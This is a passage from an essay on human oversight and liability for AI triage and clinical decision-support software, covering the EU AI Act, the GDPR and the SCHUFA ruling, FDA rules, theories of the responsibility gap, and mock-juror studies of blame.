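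Article 14 requires a design that lets people catch errors, but it does not set a share of errors that they must catch. It is particularly mild on automation bias, since overseers need only be able to remain aware of it. In the flight experiments, such awareness helped against only one of the two forms of the bias. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other features. Two competent people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. A second check on every emergency call would take time that some patients do not have, and it would help little if both people relied on the same screen.

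### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, such as software that ranks emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk through product law, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
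| On the market before those dates and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| On the market before those dates, other users | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row means that a private hospital could keep using an unchanged triage tool indefinitely without the Act's high-risk duties applying. It could also buy new copies, because the exemption covers the type and model, not the individual unit. The exemption may also discourage improvements. The Swedish researchers retrained their ambulance model when its accuracy seemed to be at risk, but a company might hesitate to do the same if regulators could treat retraining as a significant change.

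The Omnibus also softened the general duty to train staff, so organisations must support their employees' knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter rule on competence in Article 26 still applies to high-risk systems. For medical devices, however, the Commission may limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

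### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still take such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, it requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

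The word "solely" seems to let an organisation easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) write in *Humanwashing* that the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside the rule because a person is involved somewhere.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed this way out with its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications.

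The Court of Justice held that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give the loan. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit, so applying it to triage is an inference. Suppose an ambulance service's software scores waiting patients, and dispatchers send ambulances in the order of the scores 98 times out of 100. A place in the queue can affect a patient at least as much as a refused loan. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score would then be the decision, even though a dispatcher sends each ambulance.

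A court might resist this argument for two reasons. First, in SCHUFA, one organisation calculated the score and another used it. A hospital that runs its own software can answer for both steps, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller. Second, a high rate of agreement does not prove that staff draw strongly on the score, since they might have made the same choices without it.

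The Swedish ambulance trial shows how to separate agreement with software from reliance on it. Dispatchers chose the patient with the highest score in 54.0% of situations when the software hid its ranking, and in 80.9% when they could see it. If the ranking never led a dispatcher away from the highest-scoring patient, it changed the choice in 26.9% of situations, or about 58% of the 46.0% in which dispatchers would otherwise have chosen someone else. This influence is strong, but well short of the near-automatic refusals in SCHUFA. A court would have to decide how much influence between these two levels counts as "strongly".

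Even if Article 22 did apply, it would suit emergencies badly. It lets a person subject to a permitted automated decision ask for human intervention and contest the result, but an unconscious patient cannot do either, or give explicit consent. An ambulance service subject to Article 22 would need a law that authorises the system and protects patients in some other way, for instance by requiring regular checks on who the software ranks last.

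### The American test: can a clinician check the basis?

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, which means that the FDA does not regulate it as one. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
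3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

An AED fails the first condition because it analyzes a heart trace, and software that sorts mammograms fails it because it analyzes images. A chatbot for patients fails the third condition. An alert that names two drugs and the known interaction between them should pass all four, since a doctor can look the interaction up. A triage tool that weighs hundreds of inputs is harder to classify, because it can list the facts that raised a patient's score, but a nurse may be unable to tell from the list whether the score is right.

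Software that fails the test counts as a device, but this does not create a duty of human oversight. The FDA can still allow the device to act alone, as it did with the eye-screening software IDx-DR.

The FDA's interpretation of the test has changed. In its September 2022 guidance, the agency considered automation bias and urgency under the third condition. It reasoned that people rely too much on an automated suggestion when they have no time to consider anything else, so software for time-critical decisions did more than support a professional. It took the same view of software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options, or a risk score for a particular disease, and a sepsis alert therefore counted as a device.

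In its January 2026 revision, the FDA moved the concern about urgency and automation bias to the fourth condition. A clinician who has to act at once cannot independently review the basis of a recommendation, however well the software explains it. The FDA also says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

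Urgent alerts are likely to be treated much the same under either version. The new version puts the argument about time pressure in a better place, though, because a lack of time is a reason to doubt that anyone has checked the advice, whether or not it counts as a recommendation. The change matters more for software that offers a single answer in less urgent cases. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses much more often when it gave a ranked list than when it gave a single answer, although a single answer sounds riskier.

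Europe and the United States therefore give the human reviewer almost opposite legal roles. The EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and adding a reviewer does not lower a system's legal risk classification. In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation partly because clinicians are able to review its advice. If they do not review it, the American exemption loses much of its justification, while the EU's other requirements still apply.

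### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules of this kind rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which they mostly cannot do. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required that the human contribution be meaningful. All assumed that people could tell when the algorithm was wrong and would correct it. Green found little evidence for this assumption and a good deal against it. Experiments in which clinicians received wrong machine advice had similar results.

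Green's second and more serious point is that promising oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. An agency that could not defend an algorithm by its record can reassure the public that an official checks every case, and can blame the official when something goes wrong. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green says human oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

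Wilson and colleagues call the result "humanwashing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate how green they are. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Performance fell in decision tasks but improved in tasks that involved creating something. Working together also tended to reduce performance when the AI alone was better than the person alone, and to improve it otherwise.

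This is a demanding comparison, because a person and software together can do worse than the better of the two alone and still improve on what a service had before. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers made better choices when they saw the ranking, but the researchers estimated that the software alone would have done better still. That would be a loss under Vaccaro's comparison, although patients were probably better off than before the trial.

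Green's critique is about government agencies, but it applies fairly well to hospitals. It undermines the inference that a system is safe enough to use because a nurse can override it. It does not show that oversight is useless, since Adam Hart's objection prevented an elderly patient from getting fluids that might have ended up in her lungs.

### From the individual to the institution

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. An ambulance service, for example, would have to show in advance that dispatchers catch a useful share of the software's errors, rather than just state in its manual that they are free to disagree.

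Institutional oversight can also fail. The London Ambulance Service's board was supposed to question its managers, but it accepted their assurances that the system was ready. Institutional review also relies on past cases, so it cannot help a current patient with an unusual problem. It is better used to decide whether to rely on bedside oversight than to replace it.

A service could gather the evidence by mixing wrong outputs into recorded calls or old scans, where they could not hurt anyone, and counting how many the overseers noticed. It would also have to count how many correct outputs they rejected, since an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. Such tests need to be fairly large, because someone who catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing as many as one in ten in general. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, a realistic test would need 3,000 cases to include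 30 errors. Using a higher proportion of errors would make people more alert than they are on an ordinary shift.

A test can show that oversight fails without showing why. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is effective only if all four are met.

| Condition | Meaning | Example of its absence |
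|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | A nurse cannot skip a test without a doctor's permission |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to recognise a problem | A passer-by cannot read the heart trace on an AED |
| Self-control | The person is in command of their own actions | A dispatcher is exhausted at the end of a double shift |
| Fitting intentions | The person is motivated to do the job properly | A nurse expects blame only for rejecting an alert |

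Articles 14 and 26 mostly cover the first two conditions. Fatigue might fall under the "support" a deployer must provide. The Act contains little about motivation, although a hospital that punishes only one kind of mistake can undo the safeguards the provider has built in.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader framework, which grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar. It judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and distinguishes three levels of ambition. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person also detects wrong outputs. At the highest, the person corrects the errors and keeps the good outputs, so that person and system together do better than either would alone.

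They also divide oversight into layers. In their example, software checks brain scans for bleeding. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient in real time, while a senior colleague audits decisions and a safety officer watches for gradual loss of accuracy. A compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts, and could require the hospital to have the model retrained.

The layers of oversight matter most when an error produces no alert. The original Epic Sepsis Model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Nurses could not override these misses because there was no alert to reject. Researchers found them by comparing the model's scores with patients' records. Article 14's power to disregard an output does not help in such cases, but the deployer's duty to monitor the system could, if the hospital follows up patients the software did not flag.

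The framework is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that hospitals which adopt it harm fewer patients. Faas and colleagues held workshops with psychologists and computer scientists that illustrate some of the practical difficulty. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The study concerned exam grading and recorded participants' opinions of the task, so it does not show which method catches more errors. Concentrating on known weaknesses would also leave unknown ones unexamined, unless the overseers checked some of the remaining cases at random.

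## Who is held responsible when machine-supported care goes wrong

Suppose a doctor approves a wrong recommendation from software and the patient dies. The family may want someone to blame, an explanation, compensation or a change that protects the next patient, and they may have to look to different people for each. Some philosophers fear that nobody will fairly be to blame when software that learns makes a mistake, while some automation researchers fear that the wrong person will be blamed.

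### Why nobody might be to blame

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, set out the first of these worries. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine tells the operator what it will do. The operator therefore answers for harm when the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
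3. A learning machine takes its rules from examples or from its own experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. For some of the harm it does, neither has enough control to be fairly to blame.
5. Society is unwilling to give up such machines, so it will face harms for which nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a false diagnosis may suffer a great deal, but Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the designers, because they did the best they could. A human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he points out that the program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist.

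The designers could not foresee which patients would get a false diagnosis, but they knew some would, because they had chosen to accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed cases. Matthias replies that a statistical fact about a machine does not rule out errors, so it does not settle who is responsible for one. He is right about individual errors, but somebody can still be held responsible for the error rate. If a clinic expects 50 false cancer diagnoses in every 1,000 tests and arranges no second test, all 50 patients have a fair complaint against it.

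Step 3 is also strongest for machines that keep learning while in use, such as Matthias's example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building. If software changes only when its makers retrain it, they can test each version before it is used.

### Four gaps and their remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias dealt with only one of four gaps. The table applies all four to triage, and its examples and possible remedies are illustrative.

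| Gap | What is missing | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is fairly to blame | Software ranks a patient too low for a reason nobody could have foreseen | Clear duties to test the software and act on its known limits |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their choice to the person affected | A nurse cannot tell a patient why the software rated her as routine | Advice whose basis the nurse can check, and time to discuss it |
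| Public accountability | A public body that explains itself to citizens | A city cannot say how a contractor's software picks calls to divert | Contracts that require disclosure, and published results |
| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent harm and are able and willing to do so | Engineers improve a model's accuracy but ignore how many alerts nurses get | Training, and the authority to delay a launch |

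Software that does not learn can also leave these gaps in responsibility when many people each contribute a little to the harm. The overdose in San Francisco involved a doctor, a pharmacist, a nurse and whoever designed the order screen.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund may pay a dead patient's family without telling them what happened. An explanation of the software's output may satisfy the family, but one that takes experts months to produce could not have helped the doctor prevent the error. Blame does not always depend on an explanation, either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that managers can be culpable for knowingly putting an unpredictable system into use, even if nobody can explain its behavior.

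They favour a broader standard called meaningful human control. Its tracing condition requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person knows what the system can and cannot do, and understands and can fulfil their own responsibility for it. A Utah clinician whose only part in a renewal is lending their name to the prescription would not satisfy this condition, though someone at the company might.

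*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes the gaps from the patient's side. In tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, software may classify a chest X-ray without a radiologist or clinical officer reviewing the result before the next step. The paper says that patients are not told that software read the X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. A patient the software wrongly clears may go home with an infectious disease. The paper draws on published studies and a deployment guide, and notes that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about such systems.

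Brown and Yamoah want to require human override, but as Matthias noted, the experts may not be available. A clinic without a radiologist could still test the patient's sputum or send doubtful images to a reader elsewhere. It could also, without any expert, tell patients that software read their X-ray.

### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no responsibility gap because responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as two cases. If we can trace a harm back to people, they are responsible. If we cannot, it would be wrong to blame anyone, so no blame is missing. The second case addresses only blame, however. A patient who loses a leg through an error that nobody could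 have prevented still needs money and an explanation.

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks we need not worry much about them. In his view, software's autonomy does not excuse a careless manufacturer, programmer or operator, so a gap can open only when nobody was careless or malicious. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that such a gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is. If nobody has to answer for harm, people also lose a reason to prevent it.

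But Champagne's argument concerns robots that make their own decisions in a strong sense, and he says nobody has built one yet. A sepsis model's errors depend on the data and threshold people chose for it. For software like this, Königs seems closer to the truth, because there is usually an earlier human choice to examine, such as a hospital's decision to switch the model on without testing it on its own patients.

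His position still requires someone to say what counts as proper care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's comparison of AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would tolerate such failures in AI if the risk was as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this may leave engineers to judge their own work. They point out that courts in medical cases have moved away from relying only on professional opinion, which can reflect the profession's interests rather than the public's.

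In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose that the people and organisations involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. The maker of the eye-screening software IDx-DR did something like this by accepting liability. Taking on such responsibility is easier for an insured company than for a nurse, who may feel unable to refuse.

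Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps may be welcome. His example is a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Whichever she chooses, she may feel she has wronged the other, and letting a machine choose could spare her some of that burden. People in Van den Bosch's simulated pandemic found triage less morally burdensome when software did it alone. But the family of the patient who wasn't chosen may still ask why, so someone has to answer for the rule the software applied.

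### When the wrong person takes the blame

Madeleine Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), drawing on accidents in aviation and nuclear power. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. London's ambulance managers similarly blamed crews, with little evidence, for the failure of the dispatch system in 1992.

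Both problems can occur in the same event. If nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed, a hospital under pressure to name someone may still blame the last person who handled the case.

In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (2024), Tom Lawton and colleagues argue that when software makes recommendations and a clinician approves them, the clinician may become little more than a quick check on the software, yet remain legally accountable for the outcome.

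*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys software that performs better than its doctors, for example at detecting sepsis early. The clinic tells the doctors to review the software's outputs instead of assessing patients fully, and gives each doctor more patients because reviewing is quicker. The doctors then have time only to accept the software's suggestions. If a suggestion is wrong, they may bear some of the liability that belongs to the manufacturer or to the clinic that designed their work.

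Suppose a clinic allows three minutes to review each output of its decision support system, but a proper check takes ten. A doctor with 60 outputs to review has 180 minutes, enough to check 18 properly. If one of the other 42 contains an error, the doctor may have fallen below the standard of care for that patient, but the clinic's timetable made it impossible to check every patient's output properly.

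Giorgetti and colleagues call decision-support software a co-decision-maker because it interprets information about the patient, whereas an X-ray machine only records it. A human colleague who gave the same wrong advice could share the liability. Software cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so the doctor bears that share unless the software's maker or the hospital takes it.

### What mock jurors decided

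Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how people assign blame in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). About 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Depending on the version, the radiologist had no AI, an AI that flagged the abnormality, or an AI that missed it too. Two further versions gave the AI's error rate. The table shows the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, which the researchers treated as siding with the patient.

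| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with having no AI, rejecting a correct flag raised the share who sided against the radiologist by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. Making the same mistake as the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the small differences from having no AI could be due to chance. Stating an error rate helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case, but the effect in the cancer case was smaller and uncertain.

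Participants read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. Participants also judged only a case in which the AI's flag was right. A radiologist may have correctly rejected dozens of false flags that month, but none of those patients has a reason to sue. Telling jurors the AI's false-alarm rate gives them some information about those other cases.

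An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), tested how people judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice about treatment. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended a standard or non-standard drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose had no similar advantage, which suggests that participants did not simply favour standard care.

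### Whether to follow or override

The Bernstein results give doctors a selfish reason to act on flags. Suppose a missed cancer is 19 times worse for the patient than a needless follow-up scan. By the threshold rule, the scan is worthwhile if the probability of cancer is above 5%. A needless scan takes the doctor a few minutes, but rejecting a correct flag could lead to a lawsuit. If the doctor therefore treats a miss as 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1%. When a flagged patient's probability of cancer is between 1% and 5%, the doctor is safer ordering a scan that the patient would be better off without.

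Radiologists have a better incentive when the software raises no flag. Making the same mistake as the AI gave the radiologist no clear protection from blame, so radiologists still have a reason to look carefully at scans the software has cleared.

A hospital could better protect doctors who justifiably override the software by recording their reasons at the time and measuring how often the software raises false alarms on the hospital's patients. A doctor later sued for rejecting one alert could then show the court how many similar alerts were wrong.

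### Who should pay?

Liability for medical errors usually depends on fault. A court asks whether the doctor or nurse fell below the accepted standard of care. This test works well when a doctor ignored a warning that colleagues would have acted on, but badly when someone had no realistic way to notice the error.

The hospital is often a better party to hold responsible because it chooses the software, the alert threshold, the staffing and the rules for overriding alerts. It can also follow up the patients the software did not flag. But a small hospital may be unable to examine a model it buys from a large company.

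The developer can correct a fault for every customer at once. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases that are too complex for the injured person to prove. But the developer has less control over local use. If a hospital sets the software's threshold so high that it misses most cases, the hospital should be held responsible for that choice.

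Several parties can also share the liability. Under joint and several liability, the patient can claim the full amount from any liable party without working out who owes what, and that party can then ask the others to pay their shares. But Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the clinician may still bear too large a share, and that nobody has settled how to weigh each party's contribution to the harm.

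A no-fault scheme pays injured patients without anyone having to prove carelessness. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that such schemes can compensate people, but warn that the schemes may distract from explaining and preventing harm. Fines and damages have a similar weakness if a company can easily afford them.

No-fault schemes have an advantage in triage, where it is often impossible to prove that a delay caused a particular death. Suppose software wrongly delays treatment for 100 patients, which raises their risk of death from 10% to 15%. Fifteen die, and about five of them would have lived without the delay, but nobody can tell which five. Each family can show only a one-in-three chance that the delay caused the death. If a court requires them to prove that the delay was more likely than not the cause, all 15 families lose. A no-fault fund could pay each family a third of the full amount.

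When a hospital provides software to its staff, a sensible default would be that patients claim against the hospital, which could recover money from the developer if the product was defective. Clinicians would be responsible for carelessness in the work they could control. A fund could cover injuries that were nobody's fault or whose cause nobody can prove.

### What an accountable person needs

The best case for keeping a human accountable is that patients need redress and someone who can give them reasons, and that people check more carefully if they have to answer for mistakes. The same person does not have to provide all three benefits.

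A doctor can tell a patient why she relied on the software and what else she considered. If she cannot see how the software reached its score, she cannot explain the score, and she may not know why the hospital chose its alert threshold. The medical director who approved the threshold can explain that choice, so a full explanation may have to come from both of them.

Compensating an injured patient requires money and a duty to pay it. An insured hospital can pay without naming an individual, and the patient should not have to show that a particular nurse was careless before getting help with the cost of the injury.

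The motive to check depends most on the person at the bedside, and it works only if that person has the authority to reject the output, the time to examine it and some information that does not come from the software. The threat of blame provides none of these. Matthias doubted that people could supervise machines that know more than they do or act too fast for them. Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids to a patient with a dialysis catheter, had the information he needed, but a physician had to change the treatment. The doctors in Giorgetti's imagined clinic have the authority but not the time. Even people who have all three may not respond to being held accountable. Accountability for accuracy made students check an automated aid more carefully but had no significant effect on professional pilots.

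Before a hospital starts using a system, it could write down who can notice each kind of error and what they can do about it. For a false sepsis alert, that might be the nurse with the patient. For a missed case, it might be ward staff who see the patient getting worse, or someone who reviews the records of unflagged patients. If nobody has the job of reviewing those records, the hospital should be held responsible for the missed cases.
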